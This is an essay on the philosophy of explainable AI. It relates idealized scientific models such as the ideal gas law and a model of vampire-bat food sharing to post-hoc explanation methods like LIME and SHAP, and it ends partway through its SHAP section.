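# Idealized Models, Explainable AI and Understanding

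## What would it mean to understand an AI model's output?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make AI models' outputs understandable to the developers who build the models, the doctors or bank staff who use them, and the patients and customers whose cases depend on them. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow directly, so researchers have devised separate procedures that give simpler accounts of what a model did. These accounts leave things out and get things wrong, as do many of the models scientists use to understand nature, but philosophers dispute how far the comparison holds.

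A bank might use such a model to screen loan applications, refuse an applicant, and say that the main reason was "income". If that is true, it is useful for the applicant to know that income weighed more than age or credit history. But the applicant still cannot tell how much more income would have been enough, whether paying off a credit card would have worked just as well, or whether a neighbour on the same salary would have got the loan. Nor can the applicant check that the stated reason is true. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) discusses a refusal of this sort in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He argues that the bank has not given the explanation it owes if something other than income drove the decision, or if the explanation is true but leaves the applicant unable to understand the refusal.

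### Why a model's own makers may not follow it

The bank's model is a classifier, a program that takes a description of a case and labels it, here "approve" or "refuse". In machine learning, developers write a procedure that finds the rule for labelling from past cases, whereas in older software a programmer would have written the rule directly. If the model is a neural network, the resulting rule consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training starts with initial weights, compares the network's answers with the known outcomes, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developers then test the network on cases they had held back, and if it does well, the bank uses it. Nobody has to work out at any stage why a particular mix of salary, debts and age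 leads to a refusal.

The developers can see all of this. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often write the training procedure themselves. Anyone with access to the finished network can print out its weights, but nobody can survey them, in the sense of seeing what they do together.

Size is part of the problem, but the philosopher Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, puts much of the blame on nonlinearity. In a linear rule, each input contributes independently of the others, so an extra 1,000 in salary always adds the same number of points to the score. In a nonlinear rule, the effect of that 1,000 depends on everything else in the application. It might change the decision for an applicant with few debts and make no difference for one with many. Even someone who can see every weight therefore can't give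 a short, general answer about what the model does with income. Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's inner layers, partly because many different settings would predict equally well. That seems too strong, because a developer can open the file and see which weights are in use, even though making sense of them is difficult.

Training is also hard to follow. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish not knowing which patterns a trained network encodes from not knowing how its weights reached their final values. They compare training to complex systems in nature: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the course of training depends on the data. Because networks learn by means of these properties, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of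 the opacity may be impossible to remove.

Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016, which *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Intentional concealment occurs when a company keeps its code or training data secret, as the owners of the American sentencing tool COMPAS did, and disclosure would remove it. Technical illiteracy is a lack of expertise. A loan officer could read all the code of a fairly simple model and still not understand it, while a statistician would follow it easily. Cognitive mismatch remains even when the code is disclosed and the reader is an expert, because optimization over many dimensions does not fit the way people reason. In the sense that matters for XAI, a model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even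 with full access to it.

An applicant may well face all three kinds of opacity at once, and a bank has some reason to present fixable opacity as the kind that can't be fixed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers choose their algorithms, and therefore how much technical opacity there will be. Opacity can also shield them from accountability, so the paper advises against taking their claims about it at face value.

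### Explanation, understanding and the feeling of understanding

When the bank gives "income" as its reason for refusing a loan, it offers an explanation. Most explanations of opaque models are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. An explanation may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, or a counterfactual, such as "with 4,000 more in salary you would have got the loan". The bank can provide the explanation, but the applicant has to achieve the understanding, and the same letter may rightly satisfy an accountant and confuse another reader. Fleisher's definition of explainability reflects this: a model is explainable *to* a particular person, and only if the explanation that comes with it puts that person in a position to understand the decision.

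A third thing, the feeling of understanding, is easy to confuse with both. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of explanation, was wary of tying explanation to understanding because an answer can resolve someone's perplexity and still be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theories as an example. Henk de Regt later responded that the feeling of understanding is distinct from understanding itself, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. "Income" is likely to produce the same feeling because it fits what people already believe about loans, and it would sound right whether or not the model's output had depended on it.

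### Understanding why, understanding a system, and truth

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of understanding that bear on the loan, and *What Is Understanding?* (Baumberger, Beisbart and Brun, 2017) surveys the conditions proposed for each. Understanding-why is grasping why a particular thing happened, including what would have happened if conditions had been different. Someone who finds the tumble-dryer unplugged understands why it is not working and sees that it would have run if plugged in. Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject or system fit together. A person who understands the New York subway knows not only the stations but also how the lines connect and how closing one would affect the rest.

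In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez follows the epistemologist Stephen Grimm in treating understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. On this view, nobody can say what would have happened in other circumstances without some picture of the system involved, so the applicant cannot understand the refusal without understanding something of the model. The dryer example suggests that this understanding can be modest, since it is enough to know that the machine runs on electricity. Páez asks for more in the case of AI. He writes that people who merely change the inputs and watch the outputs arrive at generalizations "with a very weak inductive base", whereas genuine counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. Yet in the same paper he counts adjusting a lever and watching the effect as a way of beginning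 to understand a mechanism. It is not obvious why adjusting the salary on a loan application should be so different, provided that the person tries enough cases.

Another condition on understanding is factivity, which requires the content by which one understands something to be true, at least in its central claims. In the standard example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* takes from Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, but its owner blames an arsonist. The owner does not understand why the house burned down, however coherent the owner's story is. Similarly, an applicant who believes the bank's stated reason, "income", does not understand the refusal if the output in fact depended on a postcode. Most philosophers accept factivity for understanding-why. Philosophers disagree about whether it holds for understanding whole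 subjects and how much falsehood an understanding can contain.

A true explanation may not be enough for understanding, either. Suppose the bank's explanation software usually names the wrong feature but happens to name the right one for this applicant. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that getting a correct explanation by luck doesn't prevent understanding, as long as the person's grasp is accurate and fits their evidence. Pritchard disagrees and thinks the source must be reliable, though a person may find the one reliable source among many bad ones by luck. If Pritchard is right, what the applicant understands depends partly on the software's record with other applicants.

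### Grasp and the "what if" test

Despite these disputes, there is a fair amount of agreement, and Fleisher relies on it. Understanding comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but a layperson who has heard about temperature and drought still understands to some extent. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes grading the understanding a person has through a theory by how well the person can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. An applicant could score high on one of these and low on another.

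Understanding also requires grasp, a metaphor philosophers explain mostly in terms of abilities. De Regt gives the example of a student who correctly answers that global warming happens "because of the increase of CO2" but can say nothing further. The student knows the cause, but cannot begin to work out what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased, or after an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa's in 1883. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski go as far as to equate understanding with the ability to answer such "what if" questions correctly. Kareem Khalifa objects that the abilities involved are not special, since ordinary scientific knowledge calls on them too. They disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but Khalifa's objection does not undermine the use of "what if" questions to test for understanding.

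The test suits AI models unusually well because the answers can be checked. Anyone with access to the bank's model can raise the salary in the application and run it again, whereas nobody can rerun the earth's climate without human beings. We can ask the applicant whether 5,000 more in salary would have changed the result, and whether it would still have done so with twice the debt, then compare the answers with the model's output. An applicant who knows only that "income" was the main reason can guess that more of it would have helped, but if the model is nonlinear, even that guess may be wrong.

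### Distortion on purpose

A good explanation need not copy its object exactly. A subway map alters the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels to make the network easy to read, but it must get the lines, stations and intersections right to be useful. This kind of distortion is idealization, a deliberate misdescription of a target made for a purpose. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls idealizations "intentional distortions" and notes that they are common in the natural sciences. An approximation is an inexact description judged by how close it comes to the truth, such as giving the distance between two stations as a kilometre when it is 1,040 metres. Greater accuracy improves an approximation but may make an idealization less useful, since moving the stations on a subway map closer to their true positions may make it harder to read. *Abstraction, Explanation,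 and Effective Field Theories* (2025) observes that some writers do not distinguish idealization from abstraction, which is the leaving out of detail.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the explained model does. Fleisher measures it by agreement in outputs. If a simple rule that imitates the bank's model gives the same output on 95 of 100 applications resembling this one, the rule is highly faithful in that neighbourhood. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, require a faithful explanation to correctly report which features the model relies on, or more generally what it computes. An explanation can meet the first standard but not the second. For example, where income and postcode nearly always go together, a rule based on income may reproduce almost every output of a model that relies on postcode.

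### The model and the world

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most of its pneumonia patients were X-rayed at the bedside, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. An explanation method highlights the mark. The model-model question is whether the explanation correctly represents the network, which here means whether the output depends on the mark. The hospital's engineers can test this by covering the mark and running the image again. The model-world question is whether the network correctly represents what it was trained to predict. Here the answer is discouraging even if the explanation is faithful, because the mark is not part of the disease, and the network will probably do badly at a hospital with different machines.

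An explanation can also mislead someone about the network itself. It might highlight a cloudy patch in the lung, which a radiologist would recognise as a sign of pneumonia, even though the network's output depended on the mark. The radiologist would then have a sound belief about pneumonia but a false one about the network, and would probably trust the network more than before.

Oh and Jin, who trace the terms "model-model" and "model-world" to Sullivan, use *f* for the true relation between X-rays and disease, *h* for the trained network that approximates *f*, and *g* for the explanation that a method *E* derives from the network, so that *g* = *E*(*h*). The model-model question is how *g* relates to *h*, and the model-world question is how *h* relates to *f*. Oh and Jin prefer to call the first link "model-of-model", since *g* is a model of the network and is one step further from the disease.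 According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), computer scientists typically want to understand the model, while scientists in other fields want to understand the phenomenon.

A bank that tells a loan applicant "your income was too low, which indicates a risk of default" makes one claim about its model and another about borrowers. The applicant has a stake in both claims. The bank's developers can check the claim about the model in an afternoon by changing the salary and running the application again, but they would need records of who repaid to check the claim about borrowers.

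## How can a false model give understanding?

Philosophers who argue about false models often discuss the ideal gas law. No gas obeys it exactly, yet students who learn it seem to understand gases better. The law is *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the gas's pressure, *V* its volume, *T* its absolute temperature, *n* the amount of gas in moles, and *R* a constant. According to the law, heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure in proportion to its temperature, and halving its volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure.

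Physicists derive the ideal gas law by supposing that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give a derivation that makes it easy to see why this helps. If molecules never interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are, so doubling the volume doubles the possible positions for each one. For *N* molecules, the number of possible arrangements grows as *V* to the power *N*. The pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of that number rises with volume, which here is *N*/*V*. Multiplying this rate by the temperature and Boltzmann's constant *k* gives *P* = *NkT*/*V*, which is the ideal gas law with the gas counted in molecules instead of moles. If molecules attract each other, the position of each one affects the rest and the counting becomes much harder.

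### A law with a known error

The van der Waals equation, (*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*, corrects for both false assumptions. The constant *a* stands for the strength of the attraction between molecules and *b* for the room they take up, and setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 (in litres squared times atmospheres per mole squared) and *b* is about 0.0427 litres per mole. With one mole at 300 K, a warm room, the two equations give these pressures:

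| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal law higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.0007 atm | 0.9965 atm | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.92 atm | 4.82 atm | 2% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

At 24.6 litres, roughly the volume of a mole of gas at everyday pressure, the molecules are so far apart that the choice of equation hardly matters. At half a litre, attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by about 14 atmospheres, while the space they occupy raises it by less than 5.

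Users of the ideal law can calculate the size of this error before they rely on it. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the van der Waals pressure is lower than the ideal pressure by a fraction of roughly 0.103/*V*, with *V* in litres. Someone who can tolerate a one per cent error can therefore use the ideal law down to about 10 litres. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) describes this kind of comparison as a way of justifying the ideal law, because it shows that physicists may trust the law at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is also false, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. But it fits measured pressures better and, unlike the ideal law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

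### Bats that share blood

Nobody has an error formula like that for a model of food sharing among vampire bats. These bats must feed every night, and one that fails to find blood may get a regurgitated meal from another bat. Giving food away is an odd behaviour for natural selection to favour. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson helped explain it by modelling the sharing as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by refusing to help, but both players do worse if neither helps than if both do.

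Suppose that donating a meal lowers a well-fed bat's fitness by 1 unit and receiving it raises a hungry bat's fitness by 5. If two bats each feed the other once, each gains 4 units. A bat that takes a meal and never returns it gains 5, but if its partner plays tit-for-tat, helping only those who helped last time, the partner gives it no more meals. After a second exchange, the bats that share have gained 8 units each and the cheat still has 5.

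To get from these payoffs to evolution, modellers assume that the bats interact in pairs, that the population is infinite and that reproduction is asexual. Asexual offspring inherit their parent's strategy exactly, and in an infinite population good and bad luck average out. Fleisher, drawing on the philosopher Angela Potochnik's work, says that together these assumptions make a strategy's spread depend perfectly on its success. In a real colony, a falling tree might kill most of the sharers, however successful they had been. Biologists call the effect of such accidents on a population's genes "drift". Real bats also reproduce sexually, and many have relatives nearby.

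The observations support part of the model. Bats do return favours, though this does not explain all of their sharing. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson found that sharing among wild bats depended equally and independently on kinship and on the opportunity for reciprocation. *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013) describes a later study, with more data and controlled conditions, in which the help a bat had received predicted its donations better than relatedness did.

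Carter (2014) argues in *The reciprocity controversy* that reciprocity came to seem rare outside our own species mainly because researchers had changed what they meant by it. They took the tit-for-tat model too literally and looked for animals whose behaviour matched the strategy in the game. There was good evidence all along for the broader idea that animals help those who help them.

### Kinds of falsehood

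Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an approximation as an inexact description of a thing, and an idealization as another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the thing. For example, a body falling from rest through a thin medium has speed *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + … after time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures friction. Early in the fall, *gt* alone is nearly right, so giving the speed as *gt* is an approximation. Adding "as if it were falling in a vacuum" introduces an idealization, an imaginary body whose speed is exactly *gt*.

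Norton insists on the difference because sometimes there is no suitable imaginary system. The exponential curve for a growing colony of bacteria ignores the fact that bacteria come in whole numbers. This matters less as the colony gets larger, so the colony follows the curve more closely. But an infinite colony would not follow it perfectly, because the equation would reduce to "infinity = infinity", which describes no growth. The same caution seems right for the bats. A biologist needs only the claim that luck matters less and less as a population grows, which in Norton's terms is an approximation, and doesn't have to make sense of an infinite number of bats. Most philosophers in this dispute use "idealization" more loosely, for any deliberate misdescription, and would call both models idealized.

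Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealizations by the reasons scientists have for making them. *Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem to make it solvable, and scientists intend to put the complications back later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance but had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant system he could find. *Minimalist* idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the outcome, and scientists have no reason to undo it when computers improve. *Multiple-model* idealization uses several incompatible models because no one model serves every purpose. The US National Weather Service, for instance, uses three inconsistent models to get better predictions.

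The same equation can be a different kind of idealization depending on why someone uses it. The ideal gas law is a Galilean idealization when an engineer uses it only because the more accurate equation is too much work, and a minimalist one when a teacher uses it to show that attraction between molecules hardly matters in a thin gas.

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, think models like the one of the bats need a fourth category. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to show why animals often hold back in fights. Hawks fight until they are hurt or the opponent retreats, and doves retreat from hawks. If the prize is worth 2 units of fitness and an injury costs 6, the population settles at one-third hawks, because at that point hawks and doves do equally well. The modelled population is again infinite and asexual. These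 assumptions are not Galilean, because biologists have no plan to remove them. They are not minimalist, because the model does not represent the actual causes of restraint in any particular species. They don't fit the remaining category either, because there is no need for several conflicting models.

According to Rohwer and Rice, the game was meant to show that restraint *could* evolve through selection among individuals, at a time when biologists commonly explained restraint by selection among groups. They call such a model explanatory but don't count it as an explanation. They say their analysis also covers the prisoner's dilemma, which would mean that the bat model on its own shows only how sharing might have evolved. That seems right to me about the model alone, but Wilkinson's observations add evidence that real bats do something similar.

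### Three accounts of why falsehood helps

Michael Strevens's account, the best-known version of minimalism, starts from difference-makers, the factors whose change or removal would change the outcome. He divides an idealized model into a part that gives the difference-makers and an openly false part that draws attention to things that make no difference. For example, setting the forces between molecules to zero is a vivid way to tell people that they can ignore those forces. On this account, a false model can give understanding only if it gets the difference-makers right and distorts only what is irrelevant to the outcome.

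Even at 24.6 litres the forces change the pressure slightly, so the gas law meets this condition only if the outcome is something less precise than the exact pressure, such as the fact that halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure. At half a litre and 300 K the forces clearly matter, and the law fails. Carbon dioxide at about 1,025 K is a harder case. The van der Waals corrections for attraction and molecular size nearly cancel at that temperature, so the ideal law is accurate to within one per cent even at half a litre. But each correction alone changes the pressure by roughly 9 per cent, so a student could predict the pressure well and still be wrong to conclude that attraction made no difference.

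Food sharing in bats is harder for Strevens's account to handle, because kinship made a difference to which bats fed which, and drift may have affected how sharing spread. He could reply that the outcome to be explained is only that sharing evolved at all, and that kinship and drift made no difference to that. This may be true, but records of present-day bats feeding each other cannot show whether sharing would have evolved in their ancestors without kinship or drift.

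Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, allows scientists to distort difference-makers as well. In her view, the world has too many interacting causes for anyone to take in, so scientists look for causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. A pattern may hold only in some conditions and have exceptions even there. One event can also fit many patterns. If a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the rising pressure fits the gas law, while the trapped heat fits the greenhouse effect. Which pattern a person needs to grasp depends on what they want to know, and misdescribing other causes can keep those causes from obscuring it.

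Potochnik requires that the event really fit the pattern, that the pattern bear on the person's question, and that the person grasp both the pattern and the conditions in which it holds. The model's departures from truth must also be insignificant for its purpose. An infinite population is therefore acceptable in a model of how selection favoured a trait, even if drift had some influence, so long as drift did not swamp selection. It is useless in a model of drift. This suits the bats well, since a biologist can study the effect of returned favours without denying that kinship matters too. (Fleisher draws mainly on Potochnik's account when he defends explanations of AI models.)

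She treats the gas law in the same way and would use it to explain a pressure that deviates "some, but not too much" from the ideal value. Whether 25 per cent is too much presumably depends on the purpose. A deviation of that size should worry an engineer choosing a safety valve, but need not worry a student asking why a hot can has a higher pressure than a cold one. Someone whose model has failed can therefore always defend it by claiming a more modest purpose afterwards. Potochnik's requirement that the pattern be real limits this defence, because if bats never returned favours, the model would fail whatever its purpose.

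Catherine Elgin's account relies on exemplification. A fabric swatch exemplifies the colour and weave of a roll of cloth, and a customer knows to ignore its size. An ideal gas exemplifies the way pressure depends on temperature and volume, a feature it shares with carbon dioxide at 24.6 litres. The bat model exemplifies the advantage of exchanging favours that help the receiver more than they burden the giver. Elgin calls the false statements in such models "felicitous falsehoods" and says that they can be "true enough". On her account, a model gives understanding only if the target has the exemplified feature and the remaining inaccuracy is negligible for the model's intended use.

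How much inaccuracy is negligible depends partly on how people use a statement. The assumption that molecules don't interact is true enough for deriving the gas law, but it would not be true enough as a central claim in a theory of what gases are. Potochnik accepts this point but disagrees with Elgin about whether the statements must fit together. In her 2017 book, Elgin wants them to belong to a consistent body of commitments that people can endorse on reflection. Potochnik replies that good models often contradict each other. A biologist might assume an infinite population to study selection and a small one to study drift, and Potochnik sees no need to reconcile the two.

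These accounts also differ on factivity, the requirement that at least the central claims be true. Strevens can accept it because the false part of his model only indicates what is irrelevant. Elgin rejects it because she thinks falsehoods can be part of the understanding itself. Potochnik also rejects it, and holds that science should pursue understanding when it conflicts with truth. But she thinks scientists also gain knowledge of causal patterns. If understanding requires being right about the pattern, her position is closer to factivity than it first appears.

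### Is the false part only a convenience?

Sullivan and Khalifa think that the falsehoods in idealized models contribute less to understanding than others have claimed. They grant that an idealization makes calculations easier and some features more noticeable. They argue, however, that people could learn the same things from a more accurate model with more effort, and that the idealization succeeds only where it agrees with the accurate model. If they are right, whatever contributes to understanding in the model is at least approximately true, and the falsehoods only make the model more convenient to use.

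Without assuming that molecules don't interact, physicists can derive a more accurate model of gases called the virial equation, *PV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + ⋯. The *B* term comes from interactions between pairs of molecules and the *C* term from groups of three, and further terms can make the equation as precise as anyone likes. When the volume is large, all the terms after the 1 become tiny, which leaves the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore discover that the interactions are unimportant in a thin gas while acknowledging that they exist. If the terms had not become tiny, the ideal gas law would have led people to ignore forces that mattered.

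One might object that the falsehood must have some value for understanding, since most people would never have noticed that the forces are irrelevant without the simple model. Sullivan and Khalifa answer by imagining people who realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas particles are a community of conscious beings that has banished Einstein. Their belief leads them to a truth, but it would be strange to say that it has any value as reasoning.

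I think this argument works against the principle that *anything* that leads someone to a truth is valuable in this way. It works less well against the gas law, which leads people to correct answers about many gases at many temperatures. Sullivan and Khalifa would say the law does so because it is approximately true in those conditions. Elgin could accept that and still say that the ideal gas, though false, displays the shared feature better than a long equation does.

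They discuss a similar model, Thomas Schelling's account of segregation, but not the bats. People of two types live on a grid and move if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. Even this mild preference leaves the grid segregated. The model leaves out moving costs, racist housing policies and much else, so by itself it shows only that segregation could arise from such preferences. That claim is true, and understanding a possibility involves nothing false. Researchers needed surveys of residents' preferences to conclude that these do contribute to segregation in real cities. By the same reasoning, the infinite bat population helps to establish a possibility, and observations of real bats provide the rest of the evidence.

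Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that all the existing examples can be read in their way, and say it is now up to their opponents to find one that can't. They require that whatever people learn from a false model be supported by an accurate inference or by evidence gathered without the idealization.

Insa Lawler (2021) defends a related position, often called the extraction view, which holds that falsehoods enable understanding without becoming part of it. For example, a student who works with the ideal gas model may extract the truth that attraction between molecules has little effect on the pressure of a thin, warm gas. Only that truth belongs to the student's understanding. A student who concludes that molecules never attract each other has extracted the wrong thing. Lawler therefore keeps factivity, but unlike Sullivan and Khalifa, she allows that a falsehood may be valuable for understanding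 because it is that particular falsehood.

### When the falsehood cannot be taken out

All of this is easiest to believe about the gas law, where *a* and *b* can be changed separately. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) criticizes many philosophers for assuming that every model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts. If a model's assumptions work only in combination, there may be no separate true part to credit for the understanding it gives. That would be as much a problem for Strevens as for Sullivan and Khalifa. It would be less of a problem for Lawler, since a person might extract a truth from a model as a whole.

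The philosopher Alisa Bokulich gives a more specific example from quantum physics. In an enclosure shaped like a stadium, a quantum particle is unusually likely to turn up along certain paths that a billiard ball would trace over and over. Quantum particles do not have definite paths, yet physicists use these paths to explain the pattern. Bokulich accepts that solving the equations of quantum mechanics numerically also produces the pattern. But she thinks this gives less understanding, because the paths let physicists answer "what if" questions that the numerical solution doesn't.

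Sullivan and Khalifa point out that she names no such question. They add that someone can answer "what if" questions with a numerical solution by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. Physicists have also derived the pattern from quantum mechanics alone, and the derivation shows why the imaginary paths are a reliable guide. These replies seem strong with regard to the answers themselves, but they leave open whether a person who has to run a new calculation for each question understands as much as one who can see roughly what the answer will be.

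Philosophers also disagree about how much idealization must be removed from a false model to justify it. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that removing idealizations doesn't simply reverse the process of adding them. Scientists rarely begin with a complete description of the world and then simplify it, so there is none to go back to. Luo and Chua agree, but they think it was unreasonable to demand one. A model can gain support from another model that is only somewhat more realistic, or from measurements.

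Their best example is the black hole. The earliest models assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities in them, where the equations break down, were a product of that assumption. Nobody could remove the symmetry by adjusting a number, as one can with *a* and *b*. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions. The idealized models were right about singularities, even though no one had corrected them piece by piece. Experiments on food sharing give the bat model similar support. They cannot establish what an infinite, asexual colony has in common with a finite one, but they show that the behaviour the model was meant to explain depends on past favours.

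### The user's skill

Henk de Regt gives more weight than Sullivan and Khalifa do to how easy a theory is to use. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible *to them*, and the explanation fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone with the right skills can reason that heated molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. The virial equation contains more information, but many people can't reason with it in this way. An expert who has worked with it for years may find it just as intelligible.

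Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the world. They call the ease of understanding a model's content its *legibility*, and observe that many crackpot theories are highly legible. De Regt can exclude those theories because he also requires a fit with the evidence. He also asks for more than legibility. Sullivan and Khalifa explain that legibility need not include the ability to manipulate a model or draw inferences from it, which are the skills de Regt cares about most.

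They could still insist that the skills are valuable only because they lead people to truths, and I doubt the gas law can settle this. But the disagreement makes little difference to someone judging whether a particular student understands. Suppose two students use the ideal gas law for a mole of carbon dioxide in a half-litre bottle at 300 K, and both calculate 49.2 atmospheres. One believes the figure. The other says it must be too high, because the molecules are close enough that their attraction noticeably lowers the pressure, and that the law would be much more accurate for a 20-litre tank. Both used the same false equation, but only the second student knows what it leaves out and when that matters.

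## What do explanation methods compute, and what do they leave out?

Someone who knows which facts about molecules the ideal gas law ignores can predict where the law will fail. To predict where an explanation of an AI model will fail, a person has to know how the explanation was made.

Two imaginary lenders make the methods easy to check. Both ask whether an applicant has a steady income (*x*₁) and a clean credit record (*x*₂), counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first lender multiplies the answers, *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, so an applicant scores 1 with both features and 0 otherwise. The second averages them, *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so each yes is worth half a point. (These are not the *f* and *g* of the X-ray example.)

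An applicant with both features scores 1 with either lender. Without the steady income, the same applicant would score 0 with the first lender and 0.5 with the second. These rules are short enough to understand without software, so a reader can see exactly where each method goes wrong.

### LIME fits a line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one output at a time with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque model near a single input. It is "model-agnostic" because it only has to run the opaque model, without access to its internal workings.

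The software first describes the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered copies by switching off parts at random, and runs the opaque model on each one. It fits a linear rule to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and displays the rule's coefficients. If the model diagnoses a patient with flu, the display might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

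If *m* is the opaque model and *x* the input, LIME looks for the linear rule *e* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) · (*m*(*z*) − *e*(*z*))² + Ω(*e*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The squared term measures how far the rule's answer is from the model's on each copy, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight, which falls as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit each explanation to at most *K* features.

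Two yes/no features give four possible cases. If all four get equal weight, the best linear fit to the first lender's scores is −0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. This fit gives an applicant with both features 0.75, while the lender gives 1, and it is also off by 0.25 in the other three cases. The fit to the second lender's scores is 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, which is exact. A display that shows only the features' coefficients would therefore look the same for both lenders.

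Weighting cases by nearness changes this. If each missing feature multiplies a case's weight by *q*, each coefficient for the first lender is 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.5 when *q* is 1, about 0.67 when *q* is 0.5, and about 0.91 when *q* is 0.1. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the fit approaches −1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂. This rule correctly predicts that losing either feature would take the applicant from 1 to 0, but it gives an absurd −1 to someone with neither. The coefficients for the second lender stay at 0.5 throughout. LIME can therefore distinguish the two lenders if someone chooses a narrow enough neighbourhood.

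The false assumption in LIME is that, near the input, each feature adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation will be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the rule fits the altered copies and showing users the result. That would help here, because the equal-weight line accounts for all the variation in the second lender's scores but only two-thirds in the first's. They also point out that LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. For example, switching patches on and off can't reveal why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone does not belong to any patch.

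Banks and hospitals mostly have tables of numbers, for which LIME needs another simplification. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard version, which divides each numerical feature into four ranges and records only whether an altered case falls in the same range as the original. They proved that if the opaque model is linear, the coefficients come out in the right proportions, and that features the model never uses get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends only on the ranges an applicant's numbers fall into, so two applicants whose salaries differ by a few pounds can get completely different explanations if a boundary lies between them.

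### SHAP divides up the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine the features joining one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins:

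φᵢ = Σ (|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!) · (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The bars denote the number of features in a set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* are added before *i*.

We can compare the applicant who has both features with someone who has neither. At the first lender, adding income first leaves the score at 0, and adding the credit record then raises it to 1. If the record is added first, income raises the score from 0 to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, an average of 0.5. At the second lender, each feature adds 0.5 in either order. Both features therefore have a Shapley value of 0.5 at both lenders. An applicant might take "income: 0.5" to mean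 that losing the income would lower the score by half a point. That is true at the second lender, but at the first the score would fall by a full point.

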